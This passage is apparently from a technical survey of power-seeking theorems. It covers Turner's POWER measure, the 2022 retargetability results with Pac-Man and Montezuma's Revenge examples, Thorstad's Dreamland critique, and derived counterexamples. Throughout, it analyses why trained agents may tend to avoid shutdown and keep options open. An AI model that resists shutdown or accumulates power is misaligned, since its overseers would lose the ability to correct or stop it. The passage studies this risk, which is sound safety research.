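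where the average covers reward functions $R$ drawn from $\mathcal D$ and next states $s'$ that the agent's own policy leads to. If pol always returns an optimal policy, this is ordinary POWER.

Their example has five end states and an agent with $10^{10^{10}}$ actions. From the starting state, half of the actions lead to a left-hand state and half to a right-hand state. The left-hand state leads to two end states that are easy to find. From the right-hand state, two actions each lead to a different hard-to-find end state, and all the others lead to the fifth end state, which is easy to find.

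With independent, identically distributed rewards and $\gamma=1$, the agent's POWER at the start is the expected maximum of one draw if it acts at random, three if it can find only the easy end states, and five if it can find them all. Applying the formula to the two middle states as well, with uniform rewards, gives these values:

| What the agent knows | Start | Left-hand state | Right-hand state |
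|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| How to reach three end states | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| How to reach all five | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

An agent that can find only the easy end states has more power on the left, where it can choose between two of them, than on the right, where it can find only one. But the optimal agent has more power on the right. So the same first move is power-seeking for one agent but not for the other, even though the environment and the distribution of goals are the same. Turner and colleagues conclude that a limited agent can gain power either by improving its policies or by moving to states where its existing policies can achieve more.

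The first row is flat because every state's reward has the same average, so an agent whose behaviour doesn't depend on its goal can expect that average wherever it is. An agent's power comes entirely from acting differently for different goals, which is close to the property that the 2022 theorems use in place of optimality.

The appendix defines this measure and works through one example, but it doesn't prove that limited agents tend to seek power. On AXRP, Turner drew a safety point from the idea, which is that an agent won't seek power if it knows how to bring about some outcomes but not the ones that would give it a lot of power. He applied this to agents that choose whichever action a model of human approval rates highest, on the grounds that humans don't know how to bring about high-power outcomes either. Filan replied that many people do seek power.

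### How the modeller draws the states

In the same interview, Filan said it seemed strange that a capable Pac-Man player should stop caring whether it survives just because every death leads to the same screen. Turner agreed that agents which maximise average reward would not necessarily favour staying alive in that case, and that they would be a poor model of a smart agent.

In one four-state environment, going left from Start leads to a blank screen that lasts forever, and going right leads to an endless loop between two other states. If one state has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the loop has the higher average reward in two of the four possible assignments, the blank screen in one, and they tie in one. If three states have a reward of 1 and the other has 0, the blank screen is better in two assignments, the loop in one, and they tie in one. Neither choice has a majority in every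 orbit, so no theorem of the 2021 kind could establish a tendency towards either.

Extra detail in the states can also remove a tendency. Suppose the state in the robot's original environment, where Off is one step from Start and the two rooms are beyond the Hall, also includes a log of the robot's first three actions, which keeps recording after the robot is off. There are then eight final states, one for each possible log, and the robot is in Off in four of them. With independent, identically distributed rewards and an agent that maximises average reward, shutdown is best for half of the goals instead of a third. Most of these goals are odd, since they reward particular sequences of button presses, but whether they count as goals depends on how the states are written down. Turner conceded a related point on AXRP, that an agent that grades its actions directly, and not by their consequences,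 shows no instrumental convergence without further assumptions.

### The open questions of 2021

On AXRP, Turner also said that the paper should not by itself change anyone's estimate of real-world AI risk much, because it assumes optimal policies and full observation. The paper's discussion section mentions both assumptions and several narrower gaps. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites later theorems, including those in a 2022 paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli and a 2023 paper by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, and suggests that many of its remarks on the 2021 result should also apply to them.

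**Suboptimal policies.** Turner and colleagues first conceded that learned policies are rarely optimal, but added that reinforcement learning aims to bring them closer to optimality. In the revised passage, they drop that reassurance and expect the lack of optimality to "seriously constrain the applicability of this theory". Turner treats nearly optimal policies in an appendix to his thesis. The 2022 work closed the gap for a wide range of decision rules, though whether training produces agents that follow such rules is a separate question.

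**More symmetries.** Theorem 6.13 requires one suitable swap of states. Turner and colleagues asked whether a million such swaps would guarantee a stronger tendency. An earlier post by Turner, *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, had already claimed that if a symmetry occurs twice, the agent is at least twice as likely to take the favoured action. He later removed the post's proof sketches for rewards that are not independent and identically distributed, because he thought the actual theorems would look different. The 2022 work closed this gap by proving that more copies give larger majorities.

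Turner and colleagues expected their key conclusions to generalise to tasks that hide part of the state, but gave no proof. The 2022 theorems partly address this, because they compare the probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about, and an agent has a set of these whether or not it sees the full state. A proof would still need to show that the required symmetry holds when part of the state is hidden.

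**"Almost similar" outcomes.** One set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another only if the probabilities match exactly. If the door to the Red room sometimes leads to the Blue room instead, and no other course of action has the same odds, there is no exact copy. Turner guessed on AXRP that changing a transition probability by 0.0001 should weaken the conclusion only slightly. That is plausible for the probability that an action is optimal when rewards have a smooth distribution, but requiring a majority in every orbit is stricter. Counting cases in small environments can test whether that majority survives.

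**Discount rates near 1.** POWER changes continuously with $\gamma$, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at $\gamma=1$ also does so at rates close enough to 1. The detour shows that the same inference can fail for optimality, a question Turner and colleagues left to future work. The wasted step doesn't lower average reward, so going north maximises average reward for every goal, but at discount rates just below 1 it is optimal for only about a third of them.

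The link is more secure at a fork. If rewards have a continuous distribution, one long-run outcome is strictly best with probability 1, and a patient enough agent takes the only branch that leads there. How patient it must be depends on the goal, and no single discount rate below 1 is high enough for every goal. In the robot's original environment, for example, if Off has a reward of 0.99, the Red room 1, and the Hall and the Blue room 0, the robot chooses the Hall only when $\gamma$ is above 0.99.

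**Resources and other agents.** Turner and colleagues conjectured that when $\gamma$ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents. Their model represents other agents only as part of the transition rule. They cite earlier experiments with two-player games, in which an agent that minimised a human player's empowerment behaved adversarially and an agent that maximised it was helpful. An agent that increases its own POWER need not be minimising or maximising anyone else's empowerment. They wrote that they did not yet formally understand whether, when or why seeking POWER takes power away from others. The follow-up theorems of 2022 and 2023 concern a single agent's choices, so they leave this conjecture open.

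## Retargetability replaces optimality, 2022

The swap in the 2021 proofs relies on the fact that exchanging the rewards of two final states can move an optimal agent from one to the other. Many agents that are far from optimal would respond the same way. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (NeurIPS 2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli made this response their main assumption. They call decision procedures with this property retargetable and prove that these procedures produce orbit majorities whether or not they choose well. In the post announcing the paper, Turner called the optimal-policy setting of 2021 "a red herring for alignment".

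### Choice as a function of a parameter

The new theorems use a set $\Theta$ of parameter settings and two sets of outcomes, $A$ and $B$, and don't need an MDP. For each setting $\theta$, $p(A\mid\theta)$ and $p(B\mid\theta)$ are the probabilities that the agent ends up with an outcome in $A$ and in $B$. A setting favours whichever set has the higher probability. The parameter is usually a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, but it can be anything one can permute. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, it is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the agent chooses $A$ if the number is 1 and $B$ otherwise.

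A procedure is simply retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there is one permutation $\phi$ such that, for every $\theta$ in $\Theta$,

$$p(A\mid\theta)>p(B\mid\theta)\;\Longrightarrow\; p(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta)<p(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta).$$

In the example with six numbers, swapping 1 and 2 is enough, because 1 is the only setting that favours $A$ and the swap turns it into a setting that favours $B$. The 2021 pairing argument then applies unchanged, so at least half of the settings in every orbit favour $B$, leaving ties aside. This is Proposition 3.4 in the paper, and its proof does not rely on $p$ being a probability.

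### Six permutations and four decision rules

The main example is a cut-down Pac-Man with three final outcomes. A nearby ghost catches the player, or the player escapes and eats an apple, or escapes and eats a cherry. Let $A$ contain only the ghost, and let $B$ contain the apple and the cherry, which the player can reach only by staying alive. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can go to the three outcomes in six ways. Turner and Tadepalli compare four rules for choosing an outcome:

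- A maximiser picks the outcome with the highest utility.
- A minimiser picks the outcome with the lowest utility.
- A Boltzmann agent picks each outcome with probability proportional to $e^{u/T}$, where $u$ is the outcome's utility. The number $T$, the temperature, sets how much randomness there is in the choice.
- A satisficer sets a threshold $t$ and picks at random, with equal chances, among the outcomes whose utility is at least $t$.

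The last four columns give the probability that the ghost catches the player.

| Ghost | Apple | Cherry | Maximiser | Minimiser | Boltzmann, T = 1 | Satisficer, t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.000 | 0 |

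The maximiser survives under four of the six permutations, and the minimiser survives under a different set of four. Minimising a utility function is the same as maximising its negative, so the result for minimisers follows from the earlier theorem.

The Boltzmann agent is also more likely to survive than not under at least four of the six permutations, whatever its temperature. Above $T\approx10.4$, its choices are so random that even a ghost worth 10 gets less than half the probability, so survival is more likely under all six.

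For the satisficer, two permutations favour survival, none favours the ghost, and the other four are ties, because the ghost is then one of two acceptable outcomes. The caption to Turner and Tadepalli's version of the table gives the share of permutations that strictly favour survival as two thirds for every rule, which is wrong for this satisficer. Their theorem still holds, since it compares the number of permutations favouring survival with the number favouring the ghost, here two to none. A satisficer with a threshold of 7 accepts only the outcome worth 10 and behaves like the maximiser. With a threshold of 0 it accepts everything and survives two times in three under all six permutations.

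Satisficers look like a safe alternative to maximizers, since an AI that wants at least 100 paperclips seems less likely to cause a disaster than one that wants as many as possible. In a post on satisficers that came before the paper, Turner argued against relying on this because an extreme objective is only part of the danger. If the agent can reach most of the acceptable outcomes only by staying on, a random choice among them will usually require it to stay on. Suppose there are 99 ways to survive instead of two, and half of the 100 outcomes pass the threshold. A satisficer that chooses at random among those 50 ends up with the ghost at most one time in 50.

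### Majorities of several to one

Theorem 3.6 shows how several suitable swaps add up to a larger majority. A procedure is $n$-fold retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if, for every orbit, there are $n$ permutations $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ that meet three conditions for every setting $\theta$ in the orbit that favours $A$:

1. Each of the settings $\phi_1\cdot\theta,\dots,\phi_n\cdot\theta$ favours $B$.
2. Each of them belongs to $\Theta$. This matters if some permuted settings are not real possibilities, and the orbit then includes only the ones that are.
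3. Different permutations never produce the same setting. If $i\neq j$, then $\phi_i\cdot\theta\neq\phi_j\cdot\theta'$ for every $\theta'$ in the orbit that favours $A$.

Theorem 3.6 states that, for such a procedure, at least $n$ times as many settings in every orbit favour $B$ as favour $A$. To prove it, write $V_A$ and $V_B$ for the settings in one orbit that favour $A$ and $B$. Then

$$|V_B|\;\ge\;\Big|\bigcup_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i\cdot V_A\Big|\;=\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\phi_i\cdot V_A|\;=\;n\,|V_A|.$$

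The first two conditions imply that every set $\phi_i\cdot V_A$ lies inside $V_B$, which gives the inequality. The third condition implies that these sets don't overlap, so the size of their union is the sum of their sizes. Each has as many members as $V_A$, because a permutation sends different settings to different settings.

The theorem fails without the third condition. Suppose the utilities are 1, 2 and 3, and an agent goes to the ghost when the utilities of ghost, apple and cherry are (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) or (3, 2, 1), and survives otherwise. Swapping ghost with apple turns each of these settings into one where the agent survives, and so does swapping ghost with cherry. But both swaps produce the same three settings, so the agent survives in three settings and goes to the ghost in three, rather than surviving in twice as many. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained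 agents* (2023) restates the third condition as a requirement that the permutations have disjoint images, and applies the theorem to trained agents.

For the Pac-Man maximiser, the two swaps lead to different settings, since one makes the apple the best outcome and the other the cherry. The procedure is therefore twofold retargetable, which matches the tally of four to two. The robot's environment with ten rooms off the Hall has ten swaps between Off and a room. If the robot maximises average reward, at least ten elevenths of the permuted reward functions, excluding ties, favour a room. More generally, an $n$-fold majority means that at least $n/(n+1)$ of the settings, excluding ties, favour $B$.

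These majorities can't always be chained together. A reader of Turner's announcement pointed out that they can run in a circle. The example amounts to an agent with three settings that form a single orbit, which chooses among options X, Y and Z with these probabilities:

| Setting | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

X beats Y in two of the three settings, Y beats Z in two, and Z beats X in two, so "most settings favour" does not rank the options. The reader proposed comparing the sum of each option's probabilities over the orbit instead, which can't produce a cycle. Here each sum is 1, so the three options tie. The reader later noted that cycles also can't arise when every probability is 0 or 1, as in the test for whether an option is optimal, so the maximiser's results don't have this problem.

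### Outcome lotteries and copies

In the Pac-Man example, the player can bring about any outcome with certainty. When chance plays a part, an option is an outcome lottery, a vector $\mathbf x$ that gives the probability of each outcome. Its expected utility is $\mathbf x\cdot\mathbf u$, where $\mathbf u$ lists the utilities. The visit distributions of the 2021 paper, rescaled to sum to 1, are lotteries over the states of an MDP. Outcomes can also be whole histories of observations, so some of these results extend to agents that see only part of their environment.

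A set of lotteries $B$ contains $n$ copies of another set $A$ if there are $n$ permutations of the outcomes, each its own inverse, such that each permutation $\phi_i$ maps $A$ to a subset $B_i$ of $B$ that the other permutations leave unchanged. In the Pac-Man example, one permutation swaps ghost with apple and leaves {cherry} unchanged, and the other swaps ghost with cherry and leaves {apple} unchanged, so survival contains two copies of {ghost}. If $A$ had two outcomes, each reached with certainty, and $B$ had five, $B$ would contain two copies of $A$, and the fifth outcome would not increase the guaranteed majority.

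It isn't enough for $B$ to have more options than $A$. Suppose the player can either go to the ghost for certain or take one of two escape routes. One route leads to the apple with probability 0.8 and to the cherry with probability 0.2, and the other has these odds reversed. $B$ still has two options to $A$'s one, but it contains no copy of $A$, because no permutation turns a certainty into a gamble. For a maximiser, the favoured side then depends on the orbit. The utilities 10, 0 and 0 favour survival in two of their three distinct arrangements, while 10, 10 and 0 favour the ghost in two of three, because a certain 10 exceeds an expected 8.

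### Rules that depend only on expected utility

Theorem A.13 covers a wide class of decision rules that Turner and Tadepalli call EU-determined, meaning that their choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the options. Let $C$ be the set of lotteries the agent can choose, and let $A$ and $B$ be subsets of it. The theorem assumes that $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$, and that each permutation $\phi_i$ that produces a copy leaves $C$ as a whole unchanged. Then, in the orbit of every utility function, at least $n$ times as many members favour $B$ as favour $A$.

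The proof starts from the fact that permuting the lotteries and the utilities together leaves every expected utility the same. If $\phi_i$ also leaves $C$ unchanged, the agent faces the same list of expected utilities as before, so $p(X\mid\mathbf u)=p(\phi_i\cdot X\mid\phi_i\cdot\mathbf u)$ for any set of options $X$. Now take a utility function $\mathbf u$ that favours $A$. Since $\phi_i$ is its own inverse and swaps $A$ with $B_i$,

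$$p(A\mid\phi_i\cdot\mathbf u)=p(B_i\mid\mathbf u)\le p(B\mid\mathbf u)<p(A\mid\mathbf u)=p(B_i\mid\phi_i\cdot\mathbf u)\le p(B\mid\phi_i\cdot\mathbf u).$$

The two weak inequalities hold because $B_i$ is part of $B$. So $\phi_i\cdot\mathbf u$ favours $B$, which is the first condition of Theorem 3.6. The second condition holds because any permutation of a utility function is also a utility function.

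For the third, suppose that $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$ sent two utility functions $\mathbf u'$ and $\mathbf u''$, both of which favour $A$, to the same function $\mathbf w$. Then

$$p(B_i\mid\mathbf w)=p(A\mid\mathbf u')>p(B\mid\mathbf u')\ge p(B_j\mid\mathbf u')=p(B_j\mid\mathbf w),$$

where the last step uses the assumption that $\phi_i$ leaves $B_j$ unchanged. The same reasoning with $\mathbf u''$ gives $p(B_j\mid\mathbf w)>p(B_i\mid\mathbf w)$, which is a contradiction. Theorem 3.6 then gives the majority.

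Proposition A.11 applies this to seven rules: the four in the Pac-Man table, choosing at random among the best options, drawing $k$ options at random and taking the best, and quantilizing. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over its options, ranks the options by expected utility, and draws from the top fraction $q$ of the distribution. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximisers. With a uniform base distribution and $q=1/2$, the Pac-Man quantilizer picks the best outcome with probability 2/3 and the second best with probability 1/3, and it favours survival under four of the six permutations. For every rule except quantilizing, the proposition also covers agents whose utility function is drawn from a probability distribution.

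The class also includes odd rules, such as picking the outcome with utility closest to 5. An agent following that rule survives under four of the six permutations. The result holds for combinations of these rules too, since an agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to satisfice or maximise still uses only expected utilities.

The permutations must leave $C$ unchanged, because otherwise $A$ can be best more often than $B$ even when $B$ contains a copy of $A$. Suppose the player can choose the ghost for certain, the apple for certain, or a gamble that gives the apple or the cherry with equal chances. Let $A$ be the ghost and $B$ the certain apple. Swapping ghost with apple turns $A$ into $B$, so $B$ contains a copy of $A$. But the swap also turns the gamble into one between ghost and cherry, which is not available, so $C$ changes. If the utilities 10, 6 and 0 are assigned to the three outcomes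 in all six possible orders, the ghost is best in three, the certain apple in two and the gamble in one. The second assumption of Theorem 6.13 in the 2021 paper, that no other useful option overlaps with the ones the swap moves, served the same purpose.

### Agents that the theorem leaves out

Turner and Tadepalli's example of an agent that isn't retargetable is one that always picks the same outcome, whatever the utilities. If that outcome is the ghost, the agent is caught with probability 1 under all six permutations. It isn't EU-determined either, because its choice depends on what the outcome is, not on how much utility it has.

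But an agent that always escapes counts as retargetable from ghost to survival, even though nobody can redirect it. No parameter setting makes it favour the ghost, so there is no preference for a permutation to reverse. An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random also counts. Despite its name, the condition doesn't require the parameter to influence the agent, only that a permutation can reverse any preference for $A$.

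A quantilizer is an example of a more realistic agent that could fall outside the theorem. Suppose its base distribution assigns probability 0.98 to the ghost and 0.01 each to the apple and cherry, and that $q=1/2$. Even when the ghost has the lowest utility, the two fruits fill only 0.02 of the top 0.5, so the agent is caught with probability 0.96. The ghost is therefore the most likely outcome under all six permutations of the utilities. A base distribution learned from examples of agents that accept shutdown could have this form. Turner and Tadepalli proved their result only for uniform base distributions, but they conjecture that it holds whenever every option in $B$ has at least as much base probability as every option in $A$.

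### Agency or the number of options

Surprisingly, minimisers and random choosers satisfy the conditions of a theorem about power-seeking. The table of six permutations suggests why. The entries in each of its last four columns add up to 2, so the average probability of being caught is 1/3 under every rule, as it is for an agent that picks an outcome at random. By symmetry, a rule that ignores labels must choose the ghost, the apple and the cherry equally often on average over the whole orbit, so each has an average probability of 1/3 if the rule always chooses something.

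The average therefore depends only on the number of outcomes. The decision rule determines how strongly survival depends on the utility function, from completely for a maximiser to not at all for a random chooser. The size of the majority does not measure how capable or goal-directed an agent is.

The theorem accounts for capability by assuming that the agent can choose among the outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli note that choosing an outcome at random differs from acting at random, just as driving to a random destination differs from turning the steering wheel at random. Suppose that the player must take ten correct turns in a row to reach the fruit, with two ways to go at each junction, and that every wrong turn leads to the same ghost. An agent that picks one of the three final outcomes at random and then goes there survives two times in three. An agent that turns at random survives one time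 in 1,024, whatever its utility function, so it isn't retargetable from ghost to fruit. The theorem therefore excludes agents that can't choose their outcome, but for the agents it covers, the options determine the size of the majority.

The theorem also doesn't depend on what the elements of $A$ and $B$ represent. It would apply equally well if $A$ contained one flavour of ice cream and $B$ contained two. Turner and Tadepalli connect it to power by pointing out that the player can reach the larger set only by staying alive. The philosopher David Thorstad objects to this kind of step in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), where he places the 2022 paper among those that support a tendency to keep options open and avoid shutdown, but not a tendency to seek power.

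Thorstad's later *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* criticizes the counting of reward functions itself. Its "Dreamland Problem" replaces the single shutdown state of the 2021 theorem with Dreamland, a large network of connected states. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and it can do only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, entering it is optimal for most permuted reward functions.

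The 2022 theorem has the same feature. Suppose being caught leads to one of 100 different "game over" screens, and the player can choose which. The screens now contain 50 copies of the two fruits, and all seven rules in Proposition A.11 favour being caught by at least 50 to 1.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If the agents would enter Dreamland, designers could avoid the danger by building a Dreamland. If the agents would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly, then it was a mistake to count each state as a separate option, and the argument that agents would avoid shutdown loses its support.

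A defender of the theorem could take the second side and limit $\Theta$ to utility functions that give all 100 screens the same value. The theorem allows this, but its second condition then fails. Take a utility of 10 for every screen, 5 for the apple and 0 for the cherry. The only other permutation that gives all the screens the same value swaps the two fruits, and both settings favour being caught. If the screens are worth 0 and the fruits 10 and 5, both settings favour survival. The settings within each orbit therefore favour the same outcome, but that outcome differs between orbits. Any claim that agents tend to survive would then have to rest on how common each kind of utility function is, which the theorem does not address.

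This is close to Thorstad's other complaint, that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. A proof that most permutations of a good objective are bad shows that designers need to exercise some judgement, but it doesn't show how likely they are to go wrong when they do.

Permuted goals also don't directly predict how any one agent will behave, since an agent acts only on the goal it has. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the most natural way to connect the two is to say that an agent that accepts shutdown was lucky, because a slightly different design or training environment could easily have given it one of the permuted goals. For the six numbers in the first example, someone could check this by watching how the number gets set, but for an AI system it depends on how the trained agent changes when its designers change the reward.

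## From decision rules to trained policies, 2022

The four rules in the Pac-Man table choose an outcome directly. A trained agent reaches an outcome in two stages. Training first turns a reward function into a policy, and the policy then acts. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli treat both stages as one function. The parameter $\theta$ is whatever the designers feed into training, usually a reward function, and $p(A\mid\theta)$ is the probability that training produces a policy that ends up in $A$. Retargetability then describes the training process, and power-seeking describes the policies it produces.

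To apply the theorem to a learner, one must show that permuting the rewards changes the trained behaviour as the theorem requires. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for one small learner and give a less formal argument for agents that play an Atari game. They ran no training experiments.

### A learner with five actions

The game is Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects treasure. Turner and Tadepalli give the agent five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. They begin with only the agent's first move, where $A$ contains down and $B$ contains the other four actions.

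The learner faces a bandit problem, in which each action gives a reward and has no later consequences. It has five actions, each with a fixed reward it doesn't know. It keeps an estimate of each reward and has 100 trials. On each trial it takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with probability $\varepsilon$ it tries one of the other four at random. It then replaces that action's estimate with the reward it received. After the last trial it commits to the action with the highest estimate.

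Turner and Tadepalli conclude that this learner is 4-fold retargetable from $A$ to $B$, so in every orbit at least four times as many reward assignments favour the other four actions as favour down. Their proof starts from the fact that the learner can miss a uniquely best action only by never trying it, which has probability at most $(1-\varepsilon/4)^{100}$, or 0.08 at $\varepsilon=0.1$. If down is best, swapping its reward with that of another action makes the other action best, and the learner then almost always chooses that action. Each of the four possible swaps makes a different action best, so no two swaps produce the same assignment.

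The proof treats "almost always" as certainty and allows any starting estimates. The result can fail if exploration is rare and the starting estimates differ. Suppose $\varepsilon=0.01$, the rewards are 1 to 5 in some order, and the estimates start at 10 for down and 0 for the rest. The learner keeps choosing down until it happens to try something better.

| Rank of down's reward | Reward assignments | Probability of ending with down |
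|---|---|---|
| Highest | 24 | 1.00 |
| Second | 24 | 0.78 |
| Third | 24 | 0.61 |
| Fourth | 24 | 0.47 |
| Lowest | 24 | 0.37 |

Down is the likelier result for 72 of the 120 assignments, where the proposition would allow at most 24.

Equal starting estimates, with ties broken at random, remove the problem. The learner treats all five actions alike, so swapping two rewards swaps the two actions' probabilities exactly. If it ends with down more than half the time, swapping down's reward with another action's makes it end with that action more than half the time. Two different swaps can't lead to the same reward assignment, because only one action can have a probability above one half. The argument is exact and works for any $\varepsilon$ and any number of trials. Even a learner that never explores has the four-to-one majority, so the majority here comes from the symmetry between the actions,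 not from the quality of the learning.

A majority result about first moves also implies little about survival. Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent that dies unless it goes down at the start. An agent retargetable over actions will tend to do something else and die, whereas one retargetable over final outcomes will tend to go down, because most outcomes lie beyond that move. They regard retargetability over actions as less worrying and less useful in practice.

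### Leaving the first room

Turner and Tadepalli next consider whether the agent is outside the first room of the temple after 1,000 steps. They start with an agent that doesn't learn. Every possible screen has its own reward, and the agent brings about the final screen with the highest reward.

Some screens can appear at step 1,000 only if the agent has left the room. If there are at least $n$ times as many of these screens as other screens, then leaving has an $n$-fold majority. The proof takes $n$ separate blocks of the screens that require leaving, each as large as the set of other screens, and swaps that set with each block in turn. An agent might also leave, come back and end on one of the other screens. Such cases only add to the number of agents that leave, and a short lemma shows that the majority still holds. Turner and Tadepalli don't count the screens. They assume that $n$ is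 large because leaving gives access to many more combinations of rooms, points and items, which is hard to doubt.

Nobody would specify a separate reward for every screen, so they also analyse a simpler reward that adds up fixed weights for the keys, swords, torches and amulets the agent is carrying at the end. An agent that stays in the room can finish with one key or nothing, while an agent that leaves can also finish with just a sword, a torch or an amulet. Swapping the key's weight with each of the other three gives a three-to-one majority for leaving. The proposition is stated for all weights, but the proof establishes it only for positive ones.

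For agents that have to learn the game, the arguments are informal. The first concerns DQN, a 2015 algorithm that trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action. In published tests, DQN scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never picked up the first key, which the player needs to leave the first room. If so, it never received any reward for items, and its training would have been exactly the same for every choice of reward weights. It would have learned to stay in the first room whatever the weights were, so permuting them could not get it out. The inference about the key is the weak step, since a trained agent can score zero even if it touched the key a few times during training.

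The second argument concerns a learner that can explore three more rooms, where it can finish with a sword, or with both a sword and a key. Suppose all the weights are positive and different. Turner and Tadepalli argue that if the learner stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping the two weights would make it leave to get the sword. This assumes that the learner reliably goes for the most valuable result it can reach. But such a learner would leave under any positive weights, because a sword and a key together are always worth more than a key alone. It is retargetable only in the same trivial sense as the agent that always escapes the ghost.

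Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that solved the game by returning to promising earlier positions and exploring from there, to be more retargetable still. They speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, because a good method is one that designers can direct toward many different tasks. In their view, the reinforcement learning agents of 2022 posed little danger of this kind because they couldn't learn such long sequences of actions, not because they lacked a reason to avoid shutdown.

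The speculation is reasonable where some outcomes are much harder to find than others. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a learner that can't find the way out of the first room stays there whatever the reward. Exploration doesn't affect the majority in the bandit problem, where all five actions are equally easy to find.

### Majorities after a finite time

Many training methods approach a simple decision rule if they run for long enough. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that if a sequence of procedures $p_1,p_2,\dots$ converges to a procedure $p$ that has an $n$-fold orbit majority for $B$, then under "rather mild conditions" every procedure from some time onwards has it too. Their example is value iteration, which computes the best total reward available over one step, then two steps, and so on. Value iteration eventually finds an optimal policy, so the conjecture would imply that it tends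 to produce power-seeking policies after a long but finite run. They also expect the effect of random starting values to fade.

They do not state the conditions. The following derivation, which isn't in their paper, shows that convergence alone is not enough and gives a sufficient condition.

**Ties in the limit.** An orbit majority ignores ties, so a limit that is tied everywhere has a majority for $B$ of any size. Suppose $p(A\mid\theta)=p(B\mid\theta)=\tfrac12$ for every $\theta$, and

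$$p_t(A\mid\theta)=\tfrac12+\tfrac1{2t},\qquad p_t(B\mid\theta)=\tfrac12-\tfrac1{2t}.$$

The sequence converges to $p$, but at every finite time every setting favours $A$.

The same thing can happen in the bandit problem. Suppose down again starts with an estimate of 10 and the others with 0, and the rewards are 5, 5, 1, 1 and 1. In four of the ten distinct assignments, down ties with one other action for the highest reward. In the limit, the learner has tried both and chooses between them at random. After any finite run, there is some chance that it hasn't yet tried the other one, so it ends with down slightly more than half the time. The effect of the starting values on the probabilities therefore vanishes in the limit, where six assignments favor $B$, none favor $A$ and four are ties. But after a long finite run the starting values still break the ties, so six assignments favor $B$ and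 four favor $A$. The four-to-one majority never appears, however long the learner trains.

**Rewards that are nearly equal.** Even without ties, different orbits can need different amounts of time. Take the robot's original environment, where Off is one step from Start and the two rooms lie beyond the Hall. After $t$ rounds of value iteration without discounting, starting from zero, the robot prefers Off if

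$$t\,o\;>\;h+(t-1)\,m,$$

where $o$, $h$ and $m$ are the rewards of Off, the Hall and the better room. For any five different rewards, enough rounds make the choice depend only on whether $o$ exceeds $m$, and the Hall then wins 80 of the 120 assignments, as it does with average reward.

Now suppose we stop after ten rounds and the rewards are 1, 0.9975, 0.95, 0.001 and 0. The robot prefers Off in 64 assignments and the Hall in 56. More rounds would correct this orbit, but no fixed number of rounds works for every orbit. For any $t$ of at least 2, the rewards $1$, $1-\tfrac{1}{4t^2}$, $1-\tfrac{1}{2t}$, $0.001$ and $0$ give the same count of 64 to 56 after $t$ rounds. The number of rounds needed grows without limit as the gaps between the top rewards shrink.

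**A condition for one orbit.** Suppose that in the limit $b$ members of an orbit favour $B$, $a$ favour $A$ and $z$ are tied. If

$$b\;\ge\;n\,(a+z),$$

then the $n$-fold majority holds on that orbit from some finite time onwards. The proof has three steps:

1. An orbit is finite, so among its members that aren't tied there is a smallest gap $\delta>0$ between $p(A\mid\theta)$ and $p(B\mid\theta)$.

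2. From some time onwards, every $p_t(A\mid\theta)$ and $p_t(B\mid\theta)$ on the orbit is within $\delta/2$ of its limit. No member that isn't tied in the limit can then favour the other side.

3. At least $b$ members therefore favour $B$ and at most $a+z$ favour $A$, which gives the majority.

If the condition fails, convergence alone can't guarantee the result, because the sequence could break every tie towards $A$, leaving $b$ members against $a+z$. For the satisficer with a threshold of 3, two permutations favour survival and four are tied, so a training process that approaches this rule could favour the ghost by four to two at every finite time. In the bandit problem with tied rewards, a six-to-four split is an ordinary majority but not a two-to-one majority.

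The condition also covers any finite number of orbits, since one can wait for the slowest. Covering infinitely many also requires a single bound on how long they all take.

Symmetry can make the limit unnecessary. If the robot must pass through Countdown on the way to Off, the swap from the 2021 proof works after every round of value iteration, so the majority result for the Hall holds from the start. The bandit learner with equal starting estimates is another example. For training processes without such symmetry, the conjecture is false unless its conditions address both ties and slow orbits.

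### What the reward does to the agent

Value iteration and the bandit learner both use rewards as the quantity to maximise, but a neural network trained by reinforcement learning may not. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay, Turner argued that such a network will generally not come to value reward for its own sake. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and so shapes the agent's goals without necessarily becoming one of them. He called an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. In his example, such an agent would collect the reward for eating pizza without eating any.

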